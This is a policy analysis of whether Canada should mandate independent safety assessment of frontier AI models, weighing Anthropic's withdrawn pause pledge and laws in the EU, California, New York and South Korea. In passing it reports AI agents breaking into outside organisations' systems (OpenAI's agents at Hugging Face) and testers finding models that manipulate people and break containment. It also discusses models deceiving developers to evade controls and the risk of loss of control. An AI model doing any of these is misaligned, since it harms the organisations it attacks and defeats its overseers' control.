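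They also say that Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds, because it would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Because Anthropic's side offered this as a justification for changing the policy, it is unusually good evidence of a conflict of interest, although it doesn't show that anyone gave in to the pressure.

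Publishing a biased judgment does not remove the bias, so this argument supports using an outside assessor, though not necessarily one with the power to block a release. An assessor whom the developer hires and pays may have a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Governments, hospitals and banks have to decide how to protect themselves from frontier models, but a few companies hold most of the evidence they need. Those companies have commercial reasons not to share it, and unless the law requires them to, everyone else has to make these decisions by guessing.

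Krueger said that AI companies published most of their research until about five years ago, which helped outside researchers check systems for safety, but that they have since stopped. He wants independent experts to see how a company developed a model, what data and training methods it used, what safeguards it added and how it monitors use. Testing the finished model would reveal little of this. A government can't easily solve the problem by hiring its own experts either, because, as Krueger pointed out, the companies pay much higher salaries.

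A disclosure law is enough for much of this information, which could be published safely, but a report that explains exactly how a model helped testers with a pathogen would also help a terrorist. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its risk reports for public safety, legal compliance, intellectual property and privacy. These can all be good reasons, but it would take an independent assessor with confidential access, rather than an ordinary reader, to tell whether the company has used them to hide something embarrassing. Amodei has proposed that developers share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

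### The cost of testing longer than a rival

Two developers with equally good models might each want to spend six weeks on safety tests. If one skips the tests, it reaches customers six weeks earlier and has the revenue to train its next model sooner. Each has a reason to skip them whatever the other does, so both may test less than they would like. If the law required both to test, neither would be at a disadvantage.

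In September, Amodei described this pressure as a commercial "race to the bottom" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He and the head of Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This probably works best for practices that recruits and customers can see, and few of them will notice whether a company tested a model for two weeks or six.

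Disclosure could show how much testing each company did, but a company that tested for only two weeks could report this truthfully and still launch first. A mandatory assessment with a common minimum standard would protect careful developers better. An approval regime would protect them better still, because a developer would gain nothing by rushing through tests if a regulator could make it repeat them. Each rule would protect careful developers only from rivals it also binds, which seriously limits what a Canadian statute could do when most developers are based abroad.

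### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, and it is most tempted to when keeping the policy would be expensive. That is likely to be when the models are most dangerous. The public therefore cannot count on a voluntary promise when it matters most, and needs a rule the company cannot change.

The best evidence for this argument comes from Anthropic, which in September 2023 became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones. In its framework, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would have matching safeguards in place before it went further. The original text, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful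 models" if its safeguards fell behind.

The promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that this clause was in a footnote, that many people thought the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

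On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes TIME's reporting.

The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

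Anthropic (2026) also justified the new policy by saying that its tests had been much less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported still gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that governments and rivals would act once a model crossed a threshold, but the evidence was too unclear to persuade them.

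It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. RAND, for example, says its highest level of security against theft of model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was less apologetic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws. He thinks Anthropic could have met the higher security standards in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. He expects that without compelling evidence of danger, others would mostly have seen a pause as a false alarm. He also argues that rigid commitments can divert safety staff from more important work.

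Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public but non-binding safety goals, along with risk reports every three to six months. It must get an outside review only of heavily redacted reports on models that could greatly accelerate research. It still promises to delay such a model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that the risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and it has not matched them. It does not promise a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. By 26 May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

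In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. In an online comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept much of it, because they think admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour.

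Either view supports a law. If Anthropic broke a promise it should have kept, voluntary promises are unreliable. If it was right that no company should pause alone, voluntary promises are not enough even when companies are sincere. Anthropic itself concludes in the new policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Voluntary restraint can still be useful. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, but no law required the delay and the company was free to cancel it.

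How demanding the law should be depends on which promise it replaces. To replace a promise to publish risk reports, a law only has to require disclosure. Replacing the promise to pause until safeguards are good enough requires an approval regime, in which someone outside the company has the authority to decide when they are.

### What the developers have asked for

Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he cited the effect of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model on cybersecurity. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic calls for independent evaluation and legal authority to block dangerous deployments. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers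 that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. In November, Amodei extended the proposal to let the government also block training and internal deployment.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's in June, also includes an evaluator, but one that could not block a deployment. So two leading developers accept outside evaluation but disagree about whether the evaluator's approval should be required.

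Their support may instead reflect self-interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that accusation because they would spare small companies, but a rival growing fast enough to cross them would face costs that Anthropic could absorb more easily. Even if Anthropic's motives are partly selfish, the argument about competition does not depend on them.

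### Medicines, nuclear plants and cars

Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, told the committee that Canada regulates AI less than sandwiches. A health inspector who finds rats in a café can stop it from selling food, he said, but could not stop the owner from releasing a superintelligence instead. He wants AI companies to put their systems through something like clinical trials before release. Aguirre also compared AI companies to drug companies, which he said are just as eager for profit but must by law show that a medicine works and is safe before they sell it.

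In Canada, a company cannot sell a new drug until Health Canada, the federal health department, has reviewed the evidence and issued a notice of compliance. The company runs and pays for the clinical trials, but it needs authorisation to begin them. Nuclear power is regulated even more closely, with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission licensing each stage of a plant's life: site preparation, construction, operation and decommissioning. Each time, the operator must satisfy the commission that it will adequately protect people and the environment.

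Liam McKay-Argyriou, a student who took part in the Gen(Z)AI project, asked for AI safeguards like those for "automobiles or pharmaceuticals". In Canada, drugs need government approval before they go on sale, but carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no official approves a new model first. Someone who wants AI regulated like other dangerous products could therefore mean either self-assessment or approval.

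Frontier AI resembles medicines and nuclear power in important ways. Companies in all three industries profit from products whose dangers ordinary people cannot judge. Canada makes drug companies and nuclear operators produce the evidence but gives the decision to someone else, and both industries still operate. A reactor can harm its neighbours before it has sold any electricity, and an AI model can similarly break into another company's systems during internal testing, before its release. In both cases, the people harmed may never have been customers.

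But Health Canada approves a drug for particular conditions and doses. Doctors can prescribe it for other purposes, but its range of uses is still limited. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses, and someone might use it to attack a power grid. Aguirre proposes that companies instead build tools for stated purposes, such as detecting cancer, and show an authority that each does its job safely. That would make approval much easier, but it would mean giving up the general-purpose models that people now use for thousands of tasks.

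Drug companies and nuclear engineers can also estimate risk statistically in ways that AI testers cannot. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000 similar patients. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, which they combine to estimate the chance of a serious accident. If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests that a tester sends it, the tester still cannot conclude that fewer than one attack in 1,000 will succeed, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. They keep trying until they find one that works, and then they can share it. A model may also change after approval, whereas a drug's chemical formula stays the same.

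The biggest difficulty is the burden of proof. Krueger told the committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If he is right, a law that made developers prove safety, as drug companies must, would in practice ban new frontier models until the science improved. Tegmark seems willing to accept this. He said that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model won't help terrorists make bioweapons, and that companies that cannot prove this should not be allowed to release their products. Amodei's proposal appears to put the burden on the government, which could block a model if it presents an unacceptable risk. When the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic found it was for biological weapons, Tegmark's standard would keep the model off the market, while Amodei's would probably allow its release.

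## The case against a legal requirement

At a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called it "a real concern" that a frontier model might go rogue and do something nobody expected. He then described the government's response, which includes privacy legislation, a digital regulator, another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and an international board to coordinate model testing (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). Canada and Germany have also put $150 million into Yoshua Bengio's attempt to build an AI that cannot go rogue. None of these measures would require a developer to have a model independently assessed.

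Some opponents of a legal mandate would keep the law light while the technology and its tests are changing. Others would regulate harmful uses of AI and strengthen society's defences. Few opponents argue that frontier models are harmless. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns in several countries, thinks assessment is far too weak and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

### Keeping the law light

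In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Global News, *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*). He worried that other countries would "leapfrog ahead of us" and said Canada would be wasting its time if it acted alone and invented its own rules (BetaKit, *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*). Later that month he asked for regulation that was "light, tight, [and] right" (BetaKit, *“Light, tight, right” regulation*).

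His reasons are mainly economic. ISED, the industry ministry, published *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2026. It puts the share of Canadian businesses using AI at 12%. The government wants 60% by 2034 and expects its strategy to help add nearly $200 billion to GDP. The strategy covers the use of AI much more than how companies develop it. Max Jarvie, a technology lawyer, thinks the government left this gap deliberately to keep Canada at the forefront of AI. He told Mach (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, that the drawback is having to deal with harms after they happen.

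But the $200 billion would come from businesses using AI, so a law about frontier developers would threaten it only if the law kept good models out of Canada or delayed them. Barry Sookman, a lawyer who has negotiated technology contracts for 30 years, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 1 June 2026 how that could happen (*Evidence*, 2026). He said that international companies launch first where the market is large and the rules are easy to meet. Canada is not their most important market, so a requirement found only in Canada would lead them to launch there later. He added that he has seen contract talks drag on, and sometimes stop, because the parties could not agree who would bear the risk of a law like AIDA. He expects strict rules to send talent and investment elsewhere without making AI in Canada any safer.

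Canadian industry has made similar arguments. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked MPs for a technologically neutral, risk-based law consistent with other countries' rules. Ariel Laver, a lawyer who advises technology companies, told Mach that some in the industry had feared AIDA would be even more restrictive than the European Union's AI Act. He thinks a middle-sized economy would struggle to keep its AI companies under the strictest law. Michael Geist (2025) wrote that Canada may lose companies and capital to the United States if it follows Europe, but may have no effective answer when AI causes harm if it follows the United States.

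Sookman himself gave the best reply to his objection. He wants caution about increasingly autonomous frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe, and he told the committee that Canada could usefully adopt the kinds of laws that American states have passed. He said those laws would not unduly burden AI companies because they have to comply with them in their main market anyway. If Canada accepted the annual audit that Illinois will require, a Canadian mandate would add little to their costs. His objection is therefore a good argument against a uniquely Canadian test, but a weak one against a mandate that copies a requirement developers already face.

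Having no law also has drawbacks. CIPPIC's *Toward a Framework for Rights-Based AI Regulation in Canada* (2026), a brief from a public interest law clinic, calls legal certainty "an economic asset". The Canadian Chamber of Commerce also asked for legal certainty in its submission on the voluntary code. A company that expects an AI law eventually, but can't tell what it will contain, already has the problem that Sookman describes in contract talks.

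#### An international board instead

Solomon would like much of the checking to happen internationally. On 22 September he said he had talked to G7 ministers about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Such a board would avoid a rule unique to Canada and spare developers from repeating the same tests for each country.

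The proposed model is the Financial Stability Board, through which the largest economies coordinate their financial rules. It cannot bind its members. It works because they send institutions that can act at home, which in Canada's case are the finance department, the central bank and the federal bank supervisor. Canada has no equivalent authority for frontier models. If the new board found a model unsafe, Canada could complain to the developer but not order it to do anything. An international board would be more useful with a domestic law behind it, so it is a poor reason not to pass such a law. When a reporter asked Solomon the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to the chatbot bill and the money for Bengio, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

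### Rules that outlast their tests

A test for AI models may be useful for less than a year, but a statute can stay in force for decades. If Parliament had required developers to test models with a particular set of biology questions in 2023, they might still have to use it long after Anthropic had found such tests inconclusive. Engineers would spend time on the official test, and a company with a better method would have to pay to run both. Officials might also defend the old test because changing it would mean admitting that earlier approvals provided less assurance of safety than they seemed to.

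Sookman recommended in 2024 that Canada wait to see what other countries did. He told the committee in June that his view had not changed, because there is still no consensus on how to regulate AI. Geist told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the pressure to do something quickly was "understandable" but risky, and that some of Canada's early efforts had produced a "haphazard amalgam of proposals".

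The usual solution is for Parliament to specify in the statute who needs an assessment and what happens if it goes badly, and to let a regulator choose the tests and change them as the science improves. But Sookman objected to AIDA partly because it was an outline that left everything to regulation, which took the decisions away from Parliament, and Geist has made a similar complaint about Bill C-34. A detailed act may preserve bad tests, but a vague one gives ministers and officials a lot of power. Parliament can reduce both problems by settling the policy questions itself and delegating only the technical ones, though the two are hard to separate. For example, deciding how many successful attacks a model may allow before it fails a test is partly a technical question and partly a question of how much risk the public should bear.

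Waiting has its own risks and needs an end point. Between Sookman's advice in 2024 and his testimony in 2026, developers built models that can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The United States and the European Union may never agree on how to regulate AI, so a country that waits for consensus could wait through several more generations of models. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, argues from the experience of social media that governments should act on early signs of trouble, before the harm becomes entrenched. That is reasonable, but it supports having some law early more than it supports any particular test.

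### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

AI has thousands of uses, and many of the dangerous ones already have a regulator. Solomon pointed out in Vancouver that nobody can release an AI medical device without approval. Sookman would build on this by having Health Canada deal with AI in health care and the federal bank supervisor with AI in banks, with some central coordination. He compares AI to electricity, which is used across the economy and has no single regulator for all its uses. Each regulator would have a much narrower question to answer, as with the single-purpose tools Aguirre proposed.

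Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a broader reason to focus on something other than the model. The three, who recently founded a nonprofit called STABL, expect AI to transform society, its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, checking a handful of developers can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but not for long, because some other company, perhaps in a country with no such law, will build a similar model or publish the weights of one.

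So they want a broad range of defences, and they think resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected. If a model can break into hospital computers, an assessor might persuade its developer to add better filters, but these would do nothing about a rival's model released six months later. A hospital that fixes its software and keeps good backups is safer from both models and from human hackers. Resilience also helps when an assessor has made a mistake.

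Kapoor and colleagues criticise treating slower progress in AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They attribute this approach to some of the industry's harshest critics, who share AI executives' belief that superintelligence would overwhelm every human institution. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's impact to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake. For example, clinical trials may keep AI from curing diseases quickly, so they ask how drug testing could be made faster. They therefore see a need to rethink drug trials, which supporters of a mandate often cite as the model for AI.

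The case for regulating uses is weakest where there is no law-abiding user to regulate. A hospital will obey Health Canada, but an extortion gang that attacks the hospital is already breaking the law, and another rule about its use of AI won't stop it. Regulating uses also doesn't help with internal deployment. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, no customer had misused them, and only OpenAI could have prevented the break-in.

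Resilience doesn't have this weakness, but it depends on information. A hospital with a limited budget has to know which attacks are becoming easier before it can decide what to fix, and an assessment before release could warn it in time. Kapoor and colleagues want early warnings too. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to find out whether AI could soon automate its own development. Outsiders can run such tests on released models, but they need the developer's permission to test unreleased ones unless a law gives them access. All three also worked on *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "The importance of independent evaluation".

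A mandate and better defences are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which deserves more effort. If developers pay for the assessments, the government can still spend its own money on protecting hospitals and power grids. Security experts are harder to share, because the people who can judge whether a model is good at hacking are often the ones who could be fixing a hospital's software.

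### A certificate that makes people careless

An assessment can make the world more dangerous if people trust the result too much. Suppose developers would otherwise release five dangerous models, each doing one unit of harm. Assessors catch three and the developers fix them, so harm falls to two units if nobody changes their behaviour. But if users respond by giving every model three times as much access to their files, money and machinery, each remaining dangerous model might do three times as much harm, for a total of six units. With these invented numbers, assessment increases total harm once users give models more than two and a half times as much access as before.

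Canada has a particular reason to worry about this because its government wants more people to use AI and thinks low trust is holding them back. The strategy includes a figure that ranks Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, the government thinks people need clearer ways to tell which systems are safe to use, and it plans a certification label to help. A label designed to increase both safety and sales may be hard to withhold, especially from a Canadian company the government is promoting.

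Assessors should publish their findings instead of awarding a seal. They could report, for example, that a model gave novices little help with a named kind of cyberattack, that three testers spent four weeks trying to bypass its safeguards, and that nobody examined how well the developer protected the model's weights. A bank's security team would learn much more from this than from a seal. But most people will never read such a report, and developers would probably advertise that they had passed an official assessment whatever the regulator said. Parliament might therefore also have to restrict how developers describe the results.

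The effect may be modest. Sookman told the committee that organisations have worried about AI's reliability for years and have adopted it anyway, and that AI laws do not necessarily produce a "trust premium" that makes people use it more. Reassurance may therefore not make businesses much more reckless. However, his evidence is mostly professional experience, and it concerns whether organisations adopt AI, not how much access they give it afterwards. It also weakens the government's claim that safety rules will pay for themselves by encouraging adoption, so the case for a mandate would have to rest on preventing disasters.

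### Large companies writing the rules

A mandate would regulate the companies that understand frontier models best. When officials need to define an adequate safety test, they will ask these companies, which already run such tests and may recommend their own methods. A smaller rival would then have to copy an expensive procedure that suits another company's model. The large companies could afford it, and might even welcome a cost that keeps competitors out.

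Canada's last attempt at an AI law, Bill C-27, shows how uneven the influence can be. BetaKit reports an analysis of the bill's consultations by Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science. The government met 216 businesses and industry groups, including OpenAI and Cohere, but only 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups. Businesses and industry groups made up 85% of the total.

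These numbers are good evidence that businesses had access, but they don't establish capture. Businesses dominated the consultations, yet many in the industry disliked AIDA and were probably relieved when it died. If businesses had written the bill to suit themselves, they would have had little reason to complain. The largest developers already write their own rules when there is no law, and industry influence may be more likely to produce a weak law, or none, than a burdensome one that protects large companies.

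Parliament can also exempt small companies by applying the mandate only above a revenue or spending threshold, as Illinois does with its audits. A threshold protects start-ups, but it may not solve a problem specific to Canada. The government describes the country as home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world. Cohere, which is based in Toronto, can't easily avoid a Canadian law, but a foreign developer might sell less in Canada or dispute the regulator's authority. A badly drafted mandate could therefore burden Cohere more than its much larger foreign competitors. That is a strong argument for applying the duty to every developer that offers a sufficiently capable model in Canada, wherever it is based, but the rule would still be unfair to Cohere if the regulator couldn't enforce it against foreign developers.

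The government has its own conflict of interest because it has committed up to $240 million towards a data centre for Cohere. A minister who promotes and funds the company should not also decide whether its models are safe. An independent regulator, unlike the commissioner planned under AIDA, would be much better protected from such conflicts, especially if it had to consult people outside the industry and publish what companies asked for.

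### Prohibiting superintelligence

ControlAI thinks assessing ever more powerful models misses the main danger. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and advises ControlAI, told MPs in December 2025 that superintelligence would threaten humanity with extinction no matter who built it. He asked the Canadian government to recognise superintelligence publicly as a threat, start negotiating an international ban and prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025).

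ControlAI has briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, and its representatives have appeared before two Senate committees and two House committees. But a politician who attends a briefing hasn't necessarily endorsed a ban. Samuel Buteau, who leads the Canadian work, told the industry committee that more than 110 people had publicly supported the campaign in the United Kingdom, where it started. For Canada, he gave only the number of legislators he had spoken to.

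Their first argument against relying on assessment is about control. Leahy said that developers do not understand how their models work, because they train them on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line. An assessor can observe what a model does in a test but can't explain why, or be sure that it will do the same when it is more capable. The companies are also trying to automate AI research. If a model becomes good enough to build better models without human help, Leahy thinks it might already be too late to intervene. A test that revealed this ability would come after the developer had built the model the test was supposed to prevent.

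Linda Lapointe, a Liberal MP, asked Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's chief technology officer, how important it was for countries to have public testing institutes like Canada's. He said that knowing the state of the art was important, but that the next step was to act. Testers had already found models that could manipulate people, hack and sometimes break containment, he said, and were now "only measuring how much better they're getting".

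Perhaps the most uncomfortable objection to a mandate is that it could make a dangerous race look responsible. Suppose a developer builds ten models in a row, each a little more capable than the last, and each passes its assessment. Every certificate may be accurate, and the company may use each model to help build the next. By the tenth, it could be close to a system that nobody can control, and have ten certificates showing that it followed the rules. Politicians who might have stopped an unregulated race would find this one harder to stop because they had supervised it.

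The objection is much stronger against a mandate that only requires an assessment than against an approval regime. Alfour complains that testers keep finding dangerous abilities and nobody does anything, as one would expect when the testers have no power to stop a developer. Under an approval regime, a regulator could set a limit in advance, for example on how much of its research a developer may hand over to AI, and refuse permission to go further. It would then have to judge where a series of models was heading as well as whether the latest one was safe.

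A prohibition would need assessors too. When Kathy Borrelli, a Conservative MP, asked Buteau how a law could define what it banned, he suggested that a panel from the participating countries decide whether a system could probably compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The panel could not decide this without testing the system or examining how its developer built it. Buteau also told the committee that today's AI agents differ from superintelligence only in degree. Somebody would have to measure that difference, and a company that wanted to stay just below the limit would have an incentive to make its models look weaker than they were.

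Buteau's plan is less absolute than the word "prohibition" suggests. He wants a "trust-but-verify" regime in which countries inspect each other's supercomputers and track powerful chips. Large data centres and AI that automates AI research would count as precursors to superintelligence. Members could have these precursors under monitoring, up to a level of risk they all accepted, and would stop non-members from acquiring them. This is close to an international approval regime with a firm upper limit. He does not want the West to disarm alone and hand the lead to China. If a country broke the rules, the response would start with diplomatic pressure, followed by economic sanctions.

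That plan depends on governments that have shown little interest in being inspected, above all the United States and China. A national mandate would offer much weaker protection, but Canada could pass one without their consent. Canada would also gain experts and testing methods that would be useful if a treaty became possible. But politicians might treat the mandate as a substitute for the treaty, and if Leahy is right that superintelligence could arrive by 2030, they would have little time to realize that this was a mistake.

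### Five disputed questions

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting for a smaller chance of disaster. Others depend on five questions of fact.

1. What can tests show? If a dangerous model can easily pass, a certificate could do more harm than good, and those who want a prohibition have a stronger case. If tests reliably find at least some serious dangers, even people who prefer resilience have a use for the warning.
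2. Can assessors be independent of the developers whose models, money and expertise they need? Unless they can, a mandate may give the largest companies an official endorsement of methods they chose themselves.
3. When does a check have to happen? A check at release misses accidents during internal deployment, and Leahy thinks that even a test of a newly trained model could come too late.
4. What would it cost in money and delay? Sookman's warning matters most if developers would launch later in Canada, or not at all, to avoid an assessment, and much less if they could reuse one that another government already required.
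5. Can Canada enforce the law against developers based abroad? If it can't, the burden would fall mainly on companies like Cohere, and the models that most worry the law's supporters would escape it.

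## What transparency laws and voluntary checks have achieved elsewhere

A legal mandate is worth having only if it achieves something that lighter measures do not. Several governments already require developers to disclose their safety work, and some developers voluntarily let outsiders test their models. If these measures are enough to find dangerous models and get them fixed, Canada could copy California's law, or rely on the reports that law requires, instead of building its own assessment regime.

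### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest duties for general-purpose AI to models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations if they are similarly capable.

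The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. None of the duties requires an outsider's involvement. The act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a developer can do all the testing itself.

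The provision for outside testing is in the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees that qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, will test its model. It can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

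A signatory also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the model is safe enough to release. It can then release the model without waiting for a reply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the act, and these need not include an outside evaluator.

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In July, the EU amended the act to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as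 hiring, but it kept the August date for general-purpose models.

The Commission started using these powers quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says that more than 30 companies received them, but gives the date as 1 September. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

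Regnier was responding to a question about OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The act's duty to report serious incidents may not have covered the break-in, because the act defines such incidents by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

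By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape during testing. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that its agent was still in the laboratory, and the Commission could reply that testing is no longer confined to the laboratory once the agent is inside someone else's servers. If the developer is right, the strongest frontier AI law in the West does not apply to the accidents that have raised the most concern about the technology.

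Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size can investigate a few companies closely but cannot examine every new model.

### California and New York

California came close to passing a mandate in 2024. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything except training and evaluation. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was complying.

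Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that regulating models by their size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. This is a good criticism of the bill's threshold, but it applies equally to the law he signed a year later.

That law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. For each new frontier model, they must also publish the same kind of report that Illinois requires, in which they can state that no outsider took part. An early draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

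SB 53 gives published promises some legal force. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law would not have stopped a company from making such a change.

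California's law covers internal deployment better than most. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

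New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties start on 1 January 2027, so the law cannot yet have achieved much.

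Politicians in both states proposed a stronger duty and then dropped it. Their laws therefore show what could pass in 2025, but are weak evidence that disclosure is enough. Illinois has since decided that disclosure is not enough for at least the largest developers, and has added a yearly audit for them.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. They do not have to involve an outside assessor. These requirements apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology and could greatly affect people's lives, safety or rights. The ministry said at the time that no existing model met all three conditions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, and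 the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

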